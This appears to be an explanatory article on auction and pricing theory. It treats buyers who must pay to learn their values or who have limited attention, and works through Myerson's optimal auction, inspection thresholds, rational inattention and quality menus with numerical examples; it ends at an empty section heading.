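# Auctions and pricing when buyers are computationally limited or poorly informed

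## What does standard auction theory assume about buyers, and what does it recommend?

Auction theory is the branch of economics that studies how to sell something when the seller does not know what buyers would pay for it. In the basic case, one seller offers one item to one or more buyers. Each buyer has a value, which is the most that buyer would pay for the item if fully informed about it. The seller does not know the values and has only a prior for each buyer, which is the probability distribution the value is drawn from. The seller chooses a mechanism, a set of rules that turns the buyers' bids or choices into a winner and a payment. Auctions are mechanisms, and so are posted prices, which are take-it-or-leave-it offers. Some sellers want the largest expected revenue. Others, such as governments, want the item to go to whoever values it most. They judge a mechanism by its welfare, which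 is the item's value to the person who ends up with it, or zero if nobody does.

Standard auction theory builds on two papers. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), Vickrey worked out how rational bidders behave under several auction rules and proposed the second-price auction. In *Optimal Auction Design* (1981), Myerson found the mechanism that earns the seller the most revenue. Both papers mainly assume that buyers know what the item is worth to them and respond optimally. Real buyers often have to spend time or money to learn this value, and they misread offers and bid badly. Many researchers have since studied how the seller's best mechanism changes with such buyers. They usually compare their results with the classical benchmark, the best revenue or welfare attainable when all buyers know their values and respond optimally.

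### One buyer and a price

Suppose a seller faces a single buyer whose value for the item is uniform between 0 and 1, meaning it is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. If F(r) is the probability that the value is at most r, a posted price of r earns expected revenue of r(1 − F(r)), which for this buyer is r(1 − r). Revenue is highest at r = 1/2, where the buyer accepts half the time and the seller earns 1/4 on average. The buyer's surplus, the value minus the price when there is a sale, averages 1/8, so total welfare is 3/8. Giving the item away would produce welfare of 1/2. The revenue-maximising price reduces welfare by 1/8 because the buyer does not get the item when their value is below 1/2.

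Hartline (2013), in *Optimal Mechanisms*, uses the same buyer to show why the seller needs a prior. The best price is 0.2 if the buyer's value is 0.2 and 0.7 if it is 0.7, so the seller must average over the prior to choose a single price. Lecturers still teach the calculation this way, as in a course at the University of Edinburgh (2026). The calculation doesn't show whether another scheme, such as haggling or selling a cheap lottery ticket for the item, could earn more than 1/4, and ruling that out takes more theory.

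### Getting buyers to reveal their values

The core of the theory concerns private values, where each buyer's value for an item does not depend on what others know. Myerson uses a painting to illustrate when this holds. How much a bidder would enjoy looking at it is a matter of taste, so learning what someone else would pay gives the bidder no reason to revise it. But if the bidder is unsure whether the painting is an old master or a copy, another bidder's low estimate is a reason to lower their own. The opposite extreme is a common value, where the item is worth the same to everyone and each buyer has only partial evidence of that worth.

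In Vickrey's second-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, the highest bidder wins, and the price is the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the item at 0.7 cannot do better than to bid 0.7. Bidding 0.5 changes the outcome only if the best rival bid lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and then the bidder misses a profitable purchase. Bidding 0.9 changes the outcome only if the best rival bid lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and then the bidder pays more than the item is worth to them. Bidding one's value is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other buyers do.

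In the more familiar first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid. Bidding the full value guarantees zero profit, so bidders bid less than their value, and how much less depends on the competition. Vickrey showed that with N bidders whose values are uniform on 0 to 1, each bids (N − 1)/N times their value in equilibrium, where no bidder gains by changing strategy alone. That is half the value against one rival and two-thirds against two. To calculate this bid, a bidder needs to know the number of rivals and the distribution of their values, and must trust that the rivals have made the same calculation. Under the second-price rule, a bidder can ignore all of that, "at a considerable saving in mental strain", as Vickrey put it.

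A mechanism is incentive compatible if reporting the truth is a best response. The first-price auction is not incentive compatible, but a seller can get the same outcome with truthful reports. Suppose there are two bidders who would each bid half their value in equilibrium. The seller can ask each bidder for their value and promise to bid half of it on their behalf in a first-price auction. Bidders gain nothing by lying, because the seller already makes the bid they would have chosen; Myerson compares it to a bidder "lying to himself". The same construction works for any equilibrium of any mechanism, so a seller can achieve any such outcome with rules under which buyers truthfully report their values. This is the revelation principle. It lets the seller search for the best auction among truthful mechanisms alone, instead of among games of unlimited size and complexity. The argument assumes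 that buyers already know their values, and it fails in its usual form when they must pay to learn them.

### Virtual values and the optimal auction

Let x(v) be the chance that a buyer with value v gets the item, averaged over the rivals' values, and let p(v) be what that buyer pays on average. The buyer's expected surplus is u(v) = v·x(v) − p(v). Now suppose the buyer imitates someone whose value is lower by a small amount ε. The imitator wins with the same probability and pays the same, but values the item at ε more, and so collects u(v − ε) + ε·x(v − ε). Truth-telling has to pay at least that much. The mirror-image argument, about imitating upwards, limits the gain from the other side, and together the two force surplus to grow at the rate x(v) as the value rises. They also rule out any x that falls as v rises. If a buyer with a value of zero gets zero surplus, then

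u(v) = ∫₀ᵛ x(t) dt, and p(v) = v·x(v) − ∫₀ᵛ x(t) dt.

To find expected revenue from this buyer, average p(v) over the prior, whose density is f:

expected revenue = ∫ [v·x(v) − ∫₀ᵛ x(t) dt] f(v) dv.

In the double integral each x(t) appears once for every value above t, and those values have total probability 1 − F(t). Collecting terms gives

expected revenue = ∫ x(v) · [v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)] · f(v) dv.

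The expression in square brackets is the virtual value, φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v). It is the buyer's value minus the revenue the seller gives up on higher-value buyers by selling to that buyer. The seller gives up this revenue because higher-value buyers could bid as if their value were v, and it must leave them more surplus to keep them from doing so. Expected revenue therefore equals expected virtual surplus, the average virtual value of whoever gets the item.

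For a buyer whose value is uniform on [0, 1], F(v) = v and f(v) = 1, so the virtual value is φ(v) = 2v − 1. It is 0.4 for a buyer with value 0.7 and −0.4 for a buyer with value 0.3. The seller maximizes expected revenue by selling exactly when 2v − 1 is positive, which a posted price of 1/2 achieves. That price earns 1/4 on average, and no lottery or haggling scheme earns more.

Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, interpret the virtual value as a monopolist's marginal revenue, building on earlier work by Bulow and John Roberts. A buyer whose value is uniform between 0 and 1 accepts a price of 1 − q with probability q. Expected revenue is then q − q², and marginal revenue is 1 − 2q, which equals the virtual value 2v − 1 at v = 1 − q. Like a monopolist, the seller sells until marginal revenue reaches zero.

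With several buyers, the seller gives the item to the buyer with the highest virtual value, provided it is positive, and charges the lowest value with which that buyer would still have won. If all buyers share one prior and φ rises with v, the buyer with the highest value also has the highest virtual value. The optimal auction is then a second-price auction with a reserve price, the lowest price at which the seller will sell, set where φ(v) = 0. For uniform values the reserve is 1/2, regardless of the number of bidders. Hartline explains that the reserve matters only when no rival bids above it, and the seller then faces the same trade-off as with a single buyer.

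When bidders' values come from different distributions, the revenue-maximizing auction doesn't always sell to the bidder with the highest value. In Hartline's example, Alice's value is uniform on 0 to 1 and Bob's is uniform on 0 to 2, so their virtual values are 2v − 1 and 2v − 2. Alice wins whenever her value exceeds both 1/2 and Bob's value minus 1/2, so she beats Bob when her value is 0.9 and his is 1.3. This handicap discourages Bob from bidding as if his value were low.

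A prior is called regular if φ never falls as the value rises, as with the uniform, normal and exponential distributions. Other priors need separate treatment. In another of Hartline's examples, the value is uniform on 0 to 3 with probability 3/4 and uniform on 3 to 8 with probability 1/4. The virtual value rises to 2 just below v = 3 and drops to −2 just above it, so ranking bidders by φ would put a bidder with value 2.9 ahead of one with value 3.1, which no truthful mechanism can do. Myerson's remedy, now known as ironing, flattens φ across a stretch around the drop and treats all bidders inside the stretch as tied.

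### Revenue equivalence and the efficient auction

The final revenue formula does not depend on the payment rule, so two mechanisms earn the same on average if they give the item to the same people and leave a buyer with the lowest possible value the same surplus. This result is called revenue equivalence. For example, suppose there are two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1. The first-price auction collects half of the higher value, which averages 2/3, so it earns 1/3 on average. The second-price auction collects the lower value, which also averages 1/3. Individual prices can still differ a lot. Vickrey calculated that with two bidders the variance of the price is four times larger in an ascending auction than in a descending one, whose outcome matches that of the first-price auction. This difference doesn't matter to risk-neutral traders, and Myerson assumes risk neutrality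 throughout. Equivalence fails when bidders' values come from different distributions, because a first-price auction may give the item to the bidder with the lower value.

A seller who wants to maximize welfare has an easier problem. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, collects reported values, picks the allocation with the highest total, and charges each buyer the loss that their presence causes the others. For one item this is the second-price auction, since the loss the winner causes is the runner-up's value. Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, and the designer needs no prior. Hartline describes Myerson's auction as VCG applied to virtual values, with the prices converted back into money.

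### The benchmark in numbers

With two uniform bidders and a reserve of 1/2, both values fall below the reserve a quarter of the time, and the seller earns nothing. Half the time exactly one value exceeds the reserve, and the winner pays 1/2. In the remaining quarter both values exceed it, and the winner pays the lower one, which averages 2/3. Expected revenue is therefore 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12, compared with 1/3 without a reserve. The other entries in the table come from the same kind of calculation.

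| Buyers | Mechanism | Revenue | Buyers' surplus | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Item given away | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | Posted price of 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| 2 | Second-price, no reserve | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | Second-price, reserve 1/2 | 5/12 | 1/6 | 7/12 |
| 3 | Second-price, no reserve | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | Second-price, reserve 1/2 | 17/32 | 11/64 | 45/64 |

When values are uniform on [0, 1], an auction with two bidders and no reserve earns 1/3 on average, while selling to one buyer at the best price earns 1/4. Three bidders without a reserve bring in 1/2, compared with 5/12 from two bidders with the best reserve. Bulow and Klemperer proved that, for any regular prior, a plain auction with one extra bidder earns at least as much as the optimal mechanism without that bidder. In the one-buyer case, the optimal mechanism earns the average of max(φ₁, 0), where φ₁ is the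 buyer's virtual value, and the plain auction with two bidders earns the average of max(φ₁, φ₂). A price of zero always sells and earns nothing, so φ₂ averages zero. Replacing a fixed zero with an independent quantity that averages zero cannot lower the average of the maximum, so the plain auction earns at least as much.

Bulow and Klemperer advise sellers to put effort into finding bidders before calculating reserve prices. This advice depends on the extra bidder being serious, meaning that their value is at least the seller's own; a bidder who is serious with probability 1/10 adds only a tenth as much. They also note that a reserve price may keep some bidders away when bidders must decide whether to pay the cost of taking part before they learn anything about the item. The classical calculation omits this effect because it holds the number of bidders fixed.

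Reserve prices based on the theory have raised revenue in practice. Roughgarden (2016), in *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions*, describes a 2008 field experiment by Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz on Yahoo's search advertising. Yahoo had set the same reserve of 10 cents for every keyword. Ostrovsky and Schwarz estimated a prior for each of about half a million keywords, found that many had an optimal reserve of 30 or 40 cents, and moved the reserves halfway towards the optimum. Revenue rose by several percent, with the strongest effect on valuable keywords that drew fewer than six bidders. Because Yahoo's auction was not truthful, they had to infer advertisers' values from their bids by assuming that advertisers were playing an equilibrium. The experiment therefore supports the theory's method for setting reserves, but it is weak evidence that buyers behave as the theory describes.

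*Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (Roughgarden, 2014) argues that the optimal auction is a useful benchmark for simpler mechanisms even where nobody could run it. Suppose a seller knows nothing about the prior except the value of one earlier buyer, and posts that value as the price for the next. For any regular prior, this earns at least half the optimal expected revenue. For a buyer whose value is uniform on [0, 1], it earns 1/6, two-thirds of the optimal 1/4.

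### What buyers have to do

For these results to hold, buyers must manage four things without cost or error.

- They know their value. Myerson's own definition is a little looser: a bidder's "value estimate" is the most they would pay given their current information, so a bidder who is merely unsure still fits. A buyer who decides how much to find out after seeing the price or the rules does not. The corresponding limits are an inspection cost, which is what a buyer pays in money, time or computation to learn their own value, and a signal, whatever the buyer observes about it before deciding, that is incomplete.
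- They take in the offer. One price is easy to read, but an optimal mechanism for several items can be a long menu of options, and some buyers cannot read or compare what is on it.
- They predict their rivals, or have no need to. The second-price auction removes the need and the first-price auction does not. The limit here is misjudgement, and it is common: Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, report experiments in which people's first responses to a game often deviate systematically from equilibrium.
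- They compute the best choice. Limits of this kind include plain mistakes, problems too hard for anyone to solve exactly, and buyers who find their way by trial and error.

Myerson thought the last of these demands was light, because in the optimal auction each bidder just reveals their value. Bidders stay truthful even if the seller's priors are wrong, and the error only reduces revenue. This argument depends on the assumption that values are independent. Myerson's paper also gives an example in which they are not, and the optimal mechanism there requires far more of buyers.

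Two bidders each value an item at 10 or 100. Both values are low with probability 1/3, both are high with probability 1/3, and they differ with probability 1/3. The optimal mechanism sells to a high bidder at 100 and makes every bidder who reports 10 accept a side bet, in which they pay 30 if the rival reports 100 and receive 15 if the rival reports 10. On average, an honest low bidder breaks even on this bet. A high bidder who pretends to be low is more likely to face a high rival and loses 15 on average, which cancels the gain from buying cheaply. The seller collects 70 on average, the item's full expected value to the highest bidder. The mechanism works only if a bidder with a value of 10 knows the odds exactly and will risk losing 30, three times what the item is worth to them, to break even.

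### Two ways to model a limit

Researchers model limits on buyers' computation or information in two ways. In the first, the buyer still optimises, but weighs the cost of thinking or learning against its benefit. In the second, the buyer does not optimise and follows a fixed procedure in all circumstances.

The two-bidder first-price auction shows the difference between a bidder who optimises, taking the effort of thinking into account, and one who follows a fixed rule. Suppose one bidder always bids 80 percent of their value while the rival bids the equilibrium half. The first bidder earns about 0.087 on average, but would earn about 0.167 with the best bid. An optimiser would work out the better bid if the effort were worth less than 0.08. If the seller switches to a second-price auction, the optimiser simply bids the full value, while the rule-follower still bids 80 percent and sometimes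 loses to a rival who values the item less.

To decide whether a calculation is worth the effort, a buyer must know roughly what it would bring, and finding that out can be as hard as doing the calculation. Assuming that buyers follow a fixed procedure avoids this problem, but the modeller must then specify the procedure, and buyers may abandon it once a seller starts to exploit it. Both approaches count as bounded rationality, a label that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry applies to a wide range of accounts that depart from perfect rationality. In *Boundedly rational versus optimization-based models of strategic thinking and learning in games*, a reply to the economists Ronald Harstad and Reinhard Selten, Crawford (2014) favours improving optimisation-based models over abandoning them, because most of the proposed alternatives keep some optimisation anyway.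 The choice between the two approaches matters most to a seller who is redesigning a sale, because a buyer who optimises will respond to the new rules and a buyer with a fixed procedure will not.

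## What should a seller offer one buyer who must pay to learn what the item is worth?

*Approximately Revenue-Maximizing Auctions for Deliberative Agents* (Celis, Karlin and colleagues, 2012) describes a buyer who can have a used car for $8,000. The buyer thinks the car's value to them is equally likely to be anything from $5,000 to $10,000, and can find out more by hiring a mechanic or taking a test drive. Suppose one inspection reveals the value exactly. Buying without an inspection loses $500 on average, because the average value is $7,500. After an inspection, the buyer would buy only if the value were above $8,000, which happens 40 percent of the time and gives an average gain of $1,000. The inspection is therefore worth $400. The buyer should pay for an inspection if it costs less than that, and otherwise should not buy the car.

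At a price of $7,000 the inspection is also worth $400. Without it, the buyer would now buy the car and gain $500 on average, so the inspection helps by catching cars worth less than $7,000 to them. The seller can therefore choose a price that leads the buyer to inspect or one at which inspecting isn't worthwhile.

### Three choices and two thresholds

A buyer who sees a price p and can learn their value at an inspection cost of c has three choices:

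- buy unseen, for an expected payoff of E[v] − p;
- inspect, and buy only if the value exceeds the price, for E[(v − p)⁺] − c, where (v − p)⁺ is v − p if that is positive and zero otherwise;
- walk away, for 0.

Inspecting is better than walking away if E[(v − p)⁺], the average bargain the buyer would otherwise miss, is larger than c. It is better than buying unseen if E[(p − v)⁺], the average overpayment that inspecting prevents, is larger than c, because E[(v − p)⁺] − (E[v] − p) = E[(p − v)⁺].

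For the buyer whose value is uniform between 0 and 1, the average missed bargain is (1 − p)²/2 and the average overpayment is p²/2. Setting each equal to c gives the two inspection thresholds, 1 − √(2c) and √(2c) respectively. If c is 0.02, the buyer buys unseen at prices below 0.2, inspects at prices between 0.2 and 0.8, and walks away above 0.8. The thresholds move closer together as c grows and meet at 1/2 when c = 1/8. For larger c, the buyer never inspects and buys unseen at any price up to 1/2.

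Celis and colleagues proved that such thresholds exist for any prior with a finite average. Their proof leads to a shortcut for calculating the chance of a sale. At any given price, the buyer is exactly as likely to buy as a fully informed buyer whose value has been clipped, meaning that values below the lower threshold are raised to it and values above the upper threshold are lowered to it.

### The best price

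At a price between the thresholds, the uniform buyer inspects, then buys with probability 1 − p, as an informed buyer would. The seller's best price in that range is 1/2, which earns 1/4. The seller can instead charge the lower threshold, √(2c), and sell every time without an inspection. This earns √(2c), which is more than 1/4 once c exceeds 1/32. So the best price is 1/2 while c is below 1/32, drops to 1/4 at that point, and then climbs back to 1/2 as c rises to 1/8.

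| Inspection cost | Best price | What the buyer does | Revenue | Buyer's surplus | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | Learns the value, buys half the time | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | Inspects, buys half the time | 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.355 |
| 0.045 | 0.30 | Buys unseen | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.08 | 0.40 | Buys unseen | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.125 | 0.50 | Buys unseen | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

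Revenue doubles from the classical benchmark of 1/4 to 1/2 because uninformed buyers all expect the same value. An informed buyer might value the item at 0.1 or 0.9, so any single price loses some sales and undercharges some buyers. An uninformed buyer always expects 0.5, and the seller could charge that much if the buyer couldn't inspect. The seller discounts the price below 0.5 to discourage inspection, and the discount shrinks as inspection gets more expensive.

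The buyer can also gain when inspection is costly. At an inspection cost of 0.045, their surplus is 0.20, compared with 0.125 when information is free. Surplus stays above 0.125 for costs between 1/32 and 9/128 (about 0.07). Inspection is socially wasteful in this example because the item is always worth more to the buyer than to the seller, who has no use for it. A price that prevents inspection saves its cost and avoids lost sales, and the buyer and seller share the gain.

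A lottery would not improve on the posted price. If the buyer inspects, they are informed, and Myerson's result limits the seller's revenue to 1/4. If the buyer doesn't inspect and pays t for a chance x of getting the item, inspecting first would save them t²/(2x) on average. To prevent inspection, the seller must keep this saving to at most the inspection cost c, so t can be at most √(2cx), which is largest when the buyer gets the item for certain.

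### When the buyer's ignorance costs the seller

The seller's gain depends on every buyer being worth selling to. Suppose instead that the seller could use the item and values it at 1/2. An uninformed buyer will pay at most 1/2, so the seller can profit only if the buyer inspects the item and discovers a high value. If inspection is free, the best price is 3/4, for a profit of 1/16. That price works until c reaches 1/32. Above that, the seller must lower the price to 1 − √(2c) to make inspection worthwhile for the buyer. Profit falls to zero at c = 1/8, whereas in the table such costs made it profitable to sell to an uninformed buyer.

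The gain also disappears if the buyer can't buy without investigating. In *Complex Menus in Discriminatory Pricing* (2026), buyers learn their type only by reading the seller's menu, and a longer menu takes more effort to read. A buyer reads it only if the expected surplus covers this effort, so the seller must lower the price to compensate. In one example with two goods, where λ measures the reading effort, the best offer at low λ is a bundle of both at 1/4 − λ. Once λ passes 1/8, the seller does better by offering two separate options and stops selling to one group of buyers, so the best menu can get longer as reading takes more effort.

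*Pricing Pandora's Boxes* (2026) studies a seller who earns money only from inspection fees. If there is one item and the buyer must inspect it before taking it, the seller can charge a fee equal to the item's expected value, which is 1/2 for the uniform buyer. If the buyer may take the item without inspecting it, they will refuse any positive fee, because the item's value is never negative.

### Choosing how much to learn

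People can investigate in more ways than getting a mechanic's report that reveals everything or nothing. They can look for a few minutes, concentrate on one doubt and stop when they are sure enough. Economists model this with rational inattention, a theory Christopher Sims developed in papers from 1998 and 2003. The buyer can choose any signal about their value, however detailed, at a cost that rises with how informative the signal is.

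Take the uniform buyer again, and let the cost of learning be κ times the variance of the buyer's estimate after learning. A buyer who learns nothing keeps an estimate of 1/2 and pays nothing, while one who learns the exact value pays κ/12. If κ is at least 1 and the price p is in the middle range, the buyer does best to learn until the estimate is 1/(4κ) above or below the price. The chance of a sale is then 1/2 + 2κ(1/2 − p). *Search and Competition with Flexible Investigations* (2021) gives this formula for a general average value and derives the monopolist's best response.

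The seller's best price is 0.375 at κ = 1, where the buyer buys three-quarters of the time and revenue is 0.281. From κ = 1.5 on, the seller sets the price low enough that the buyer buys without learning the item's value. The best price is then 1/2 − 1/(4κ), which rises from 1/3 toward 1/2 as information becomes more expensive. The pattern is the same as for inspections, but without the sudden drop. Here too, a moderate cost helps the buyer, whose surplus is 1/6 at κ = 1.5 and 1/8 when information is free.

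### Which offers can a seller make to an inattentive buyer?

A seller might do better with a menu of lotteries than with a single price. Mensch (2022), in *Screening Inattentive Buyers*, worked out the seller's best menu for a buyer who can learn flexibly. In his leading example, the buyer values the item at 0 or 6 with equal probability. The cost of learning is the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the two values are equally likely and zero when the buyer is certain.

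If this buyer could learn nothing, the seller would charge 3, the average value. But at that price the buyer gains nothing from buying unseen and would do better to learn a little. Suppose a signal moves the buyer's belief that the value is 6 from 0.5 to either 0.6 or 0.4. Buying only after good news gives an average gain of 0.3, while the signal costs about 0.02. In general, the gain from a small signal is proportional to its strength and the cost is proportional to the square of its strength, so a buyer who is indifferent about buying always learns something.

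Suppose the seller wants the buyer to learn until their estimate is either 5 or 1, and charges 5. The buyer would get no surplus even after good news, so they learn nothing. Mensch calculates that if the buyer takes nothing after bad news, the only offer that leads them to these two estimates is a 53.6 percent chance of the item for a payment of 1.61.

The reason is that an optimising buyer's learning ties the options together. Each option the buyer sometimes chooses goes with one belief, because two signals that led to the same choice would waste effort. The buyer could also adjust the signal so that, when the value is really 6, it points to one option slightly more often and to another slightly less often. At the optimum no such adjustment can pay, whether the true value is 6 or 0. For entropy costs these conditions become two equations. Write μ for the belief that the value is 6 when the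 buyer takes a chance x at payment t, and μ′, x′ and t′ for the same quantities at another option. Then, if κ is the cost per unit of entropy,

ln[μ′/(1 − μ′)] − ln[μ/(1 − μ)] = 6(x′ − x)/κ,

t′ − t = κ · ln[(1 − μ)/(1 − μ′)].

Once the seller has settled the belief at which the buyer takes nothing and pays nothing, the equations fix the belief and payment that go with every other chance of getting the item. Mensch calls the resulting list of chances, payments and beliefs a contour mechanism. With κ = 1 and a belief of 1/6 at the bottom, the list includes these points:

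| Chance of getting the item | Payment | Belief that the value is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 0.536 | 1.61 | 0.833 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 0.880 |
| 1 | 4.22 | 0.988 |

The seller can leave out any of these options but can't change an option's price without changing the beliefs that go with it. This restricts the seller much more than Myerson's setting does, where the seller can use any rule that gives a buyer with a higher value a higher chance of getting the item.

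### Choosing the buyer's beliefs

The buyer is indifferent among all signals whose resulting beliefs lie on the contour and average to the prior of 1/2. The seller can therefore choose which of those signals the buyer acquires by choosing the options on the menu. This makes the problem one of Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender chooses what evidence a receiver will see, given that the receiver's possible beliefs must average to the prior.

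Persuasion problems have a well-known graphical solution. The seller plots the payment on the contour against the buyer's belief. If the buyer ends up at one of two beliefs, a straight line joins the corresponding points on the curve, and its height at the prior is the seller's average revenue. The seller finds the line that is highest at the prior, then repeats this for other contours, meaning other starting beliefs. If there are K possible values, the best menu needs at most K options, one of which always sells the item for certain.

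In the example the curve bends upwards, so the highest line joins its two ends, where the buyer gets the item either for certain or not at all, which amounts to a posted price. With a starting belief of 1/6, offering the 53.6 percent chance earns 0.80 on average, while offering the item for certain at 4.22 earns 1.71. The best starting belief is slightly lower, at 0.14, with a price of about 4.05 and revenue of about 1.73. Repeating the calculation for other costs of information gives the following results.

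| Cost per unit of entropy, κ | Best price | Chance of sale | Revenue | Buyer's surplus, net of learning costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 50% | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5.59 | 49% | 2.75 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 4.05 | 43% | 1.73 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 2.84 | 53% | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 93% | 1.70 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 2.56 | 100% | 2.56 | 0.44 |

At κ = 10 the buyer learns nothing, and revenue returns to 3 as information becomes still more expensive. At intermediate costs, revenue falls to half of the classical benchmark. Costly learning never hurt the seller this way when the buyer's value was uniform. When the value is 0 or 6, a price of 6 already takes all the surplus of an informed buyer, so costly learning can only force the seller to give some of it up.

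The buyer also gets more surplus than their private information alone would give them. At κ = 1, they buy when their estimate reaches 5.91 and pay 4.05. If the same signal had been fixed before the seller set the price, the seller could have charged 5.91. Here, a price that high would leave the buyer no reason to learn.

Mensch proves that, with two possible values, a posted price is optimal for every starting belief whenever the payment curve bends the same way throughout. If it bends upwards, the seller wants as much learning as possible. If it bends downwards, the seller wants none and sells to everyone. Curves of mixed shape can call for a lottery. In his example, the marginal cost of learning jumps just above the prior belief of 0.5 and rises only slowly between 0.4 and 0.5. The buyer's belief nearly always ends up just above 0.5, where they buy for certain, and occasionally at 0.4,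 where they take a cheaper chance of getting the item. Pushing the lower belief down until the buyer took nothing would lose the revenue from the lottery and make the higher belief only slightly more likely. So the classical result that haggling never beats a fixed price doesn't hold for all inattentive buyers, though it does hold for entropy and variance costs, the two forms researchers use most. Auctions with several such buyers need a further constraint, because the seller can't promise the same item to everyone.

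### Menus of qualities

Many sellers offer the same kind of product in several qualities, such as insurance plans with more or less cover. In the standard model, buyers know how much they value quality. The seller sells the efficient quality to those who value it most, and lowers the quality of cheaper versions below the efficient level so that those buyers won't switch to them. *Screening Costly Information* (Thereze, 2023) studies what changes if buyers see the menu first and then pay to learn their own taste. *Monopoly, Quality, and Costly Information* (Mensch, Ravid and Thereze, 2022; revised August 2026) supersedes that paper and extends the analysis to many possible tastes.

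In one of the later paper's examples, a buyer's taste θ is 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, and the buyer gets θq − t from quality q at price t. Making quality q costs the seller q²/2. Learning about θ costs the buyer κ/2 times the variance of their estimate of θ.

When learning is free, the seller offers a quality of 0.9 at a price of 0.81. A keen buyer is just willing to pay this and a buyer who isn't keen buys nothing, so profit averages 0.2025 and the buyer gets no surplus. When κ is 0.1, learning one's taste exactly costs 0.008, and the buyer won't pay that to reach a deal that gives them no surplus. A price cut of 0.016, which the buyer would benefit from half the time, would cover the cost, but the buyer would then do better by stopping a little short of certainty. To prevent this, the seller has to cut the price by 0.032, to 0.778. The buyer ends up 0.008 ahead after paying for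 the information, and the seller's average profit falls to 0.1865.

At κ = 4, the seller prefers that the buyer learn nothing. If learning were impossible, the seller would offer a quality of 0.5 at a price of 0.25 and earn 0.125. Since the buyer can learn, the seller must offer a discount of q²/(2κ) to discourage learning. The discount grows with quality, so the seller lowers quality to 0.4 and charges 0.18. Profit is 0.10 and the buyer's surplus is 0.02. Quality is too low even though no one has private information. When κ rises to 9, a smaller discount is enough to discourage learning, so profit rises to 0.1125 and the buyer's surplus falls to about 0.011.

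Mensch and colleagues prove that this example's results at very high and very low information costs are typical. When the cost is high enough, the buyer learns nothing, and raising it further increases profit and hurts the buyer. When the cost is low enough, the buyer learns everything, and raising it lowers profit. This second result requires a finite number of tastes and a regularity condition like Myerson's. With two possible tastes, the buyer always gains from small costs. With more, it depends on the prior and on how the cost rises with the precision of the signal. Thereze found that profit is U-shaped in the cost of learning, but Mensch and colleagues give examples in their more general model where profit doesn't follow a U at intermediate costs.

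When learning is expensive, the models also predict that quality will be too low for every buyer, even the keenest. This is partly because of the discount just described and partly because the gap between qualities affects how much buyers learn. Buyers lose more from a wrong choice when the gap is wide, so they investigate more. A seller who wants less investigation narrows the gap, and may do so by lowering the top quality. *Information Intermediaries in Monopolistic Screening* (2026) finds that the top quality stays efficient if an intermediary, instead of the buyer, decides what the buyer learns, because the seller can then improve the best product and raise its price without changing the intermediary's choice.

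In the standard model, a seller facing a continuous range of tastes usually offers many qualities. Mensch and colleagues show that if the buyer's learning costs are steep enough, two options are always sufficient. To persuade the buyer to distinguish among more options, the seller would have to offer larger differences in quality than it wants to.

### Why helping buyers choose can hurt them

Governments often try to make products easier to compare. Thereze discusses HealthCost, a New Hampshire website where patients can compare what procedures would cost them at different providers. If prices and products stay the same, such a tool can only help, because buyers make fewer mistakes with less effort. In the worked example, though, cutting κ from 0.1 to 0 would eliminate the buyer's entire surplus of 0.008, because the seller would no longer need to reward them for learning. When κ is high,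 lowering it helps the buyer, because a credible threat to investigate forces the seller to give a bigger discount.

This argument assumes that the seller redesigns the menu in response, and neither paper tests that with market data. It also depends on the seller committing to the menu before the buyer learns. Thereze notes that if the two sides move at the same time, cheap information can be much worse for the buyer than free information. *Comparison Shopping* (2023) finds that even when two sellers compete, a higher cost of information helps buyers if the cost is low and hurts them if it is high. A buyer who knows less sees the two products as closer substitutes, so the sellers compete harder on price, but the buyer is also more likely to choose the wrong product.

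The same reasoning predicts when sellers will help buyers learn. In the table for Mensch's example, a seller facing κ = 1 would gain by lowering it to 0.1, and one facing κ = 3 would gain by raising it to 10. Thereze expects sellers to offer comparison tools where learning is already fairly easy and to obscure their products where it is hard. In *Trial Length, Pricing, and Rationally Inattentive Customers* (2025), a firm offering a free trial sets how hard it is for customers to evaluate a subscription by choosing the trial's length.

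### When the seller knows the quality and the buyer does not

So far the seller has known no more than the buyer about what the item is worth to the buyer. Often, though, the seller knows the product's quality and the buyer doesn't, so the price itself may be evidence of quality. *Pricing When Customers Have Limited Attention*, by Boyacı and Akçay, analyses a firm selling one product to customers whose attention to its quality is limited. It first finds the firm's best price when customers infer nothing from the price, and then lets them treat it as a signal of quality. It shows that a firm can lose significant profit by ignoring either the limits on customers' attention or their ability to direct it where it matters.

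Martin (2017), in *Strategic pricing with rational inattention to quality*, finds an equilibrium in which sellers of good products charge a high price and sellers of poor ones sometimes charge it too. If the buyer trusted the high price completely, he would have no reason to check the product and every seller of poor goods would charge it, whereas perfect checking would end the imitation. Because attention is costly, the buyer checks imperfectly, and some imitation survives at a rate the model determines.

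The buyers discussed so far understand how little they know and allow for it. *Mechanism Design with Endogenous Perception* (2024) instead considers a buyer who, when inattentive, may fall for hype and buy whatever their true value. The seller can encourage attention by raising the payoff from attention or lowering the payoff from inattention. Which works better depends on how the misperception arises, and the answer can differ between two cases in which attentive and inattentive buyers end up with the same range of perceptions. Either way, a strong incentive to pay attention calls for a coarse menu of outcomes, so that an inattentive buyer's choices differ sharply from an attentive buyer's. The seller then gives up some of the fine distinctions between buyers that a longer menu would allow.

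## Who gains when the buyer knows less?

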